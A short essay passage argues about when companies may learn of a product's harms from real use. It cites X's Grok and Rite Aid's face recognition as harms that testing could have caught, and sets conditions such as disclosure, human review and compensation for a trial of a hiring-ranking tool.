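The argument for learning about a product's harms through its use is sound for harms that careful tests could not find at reasonable cost. It doesn't excuse X or Rite Aid, because simple tests could have revealed the problems with X's Grok and the face-recognition system in Rite Aid's shops. It also doesn't justify releasing a product to everyone at once, because a company can often learn the same thing from a smaller group.

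Even a small release is hard to defend if the possible harm is severe and irreversible, because noticing it quickly doesn't help the first person it happens to. If the harm is milder, a company can reasonably learn from real use as long as it tells the people affected, can detect and stop the harm quickly, and compensates anyone the product hurts. The hiring company could meet these conditions by telling applicants about the trial, having a recruiter read every application the product ranks low, and compensating any applicants it still harmed. The employers would lose most of the time savings they hoped for, but only until the trial ended.
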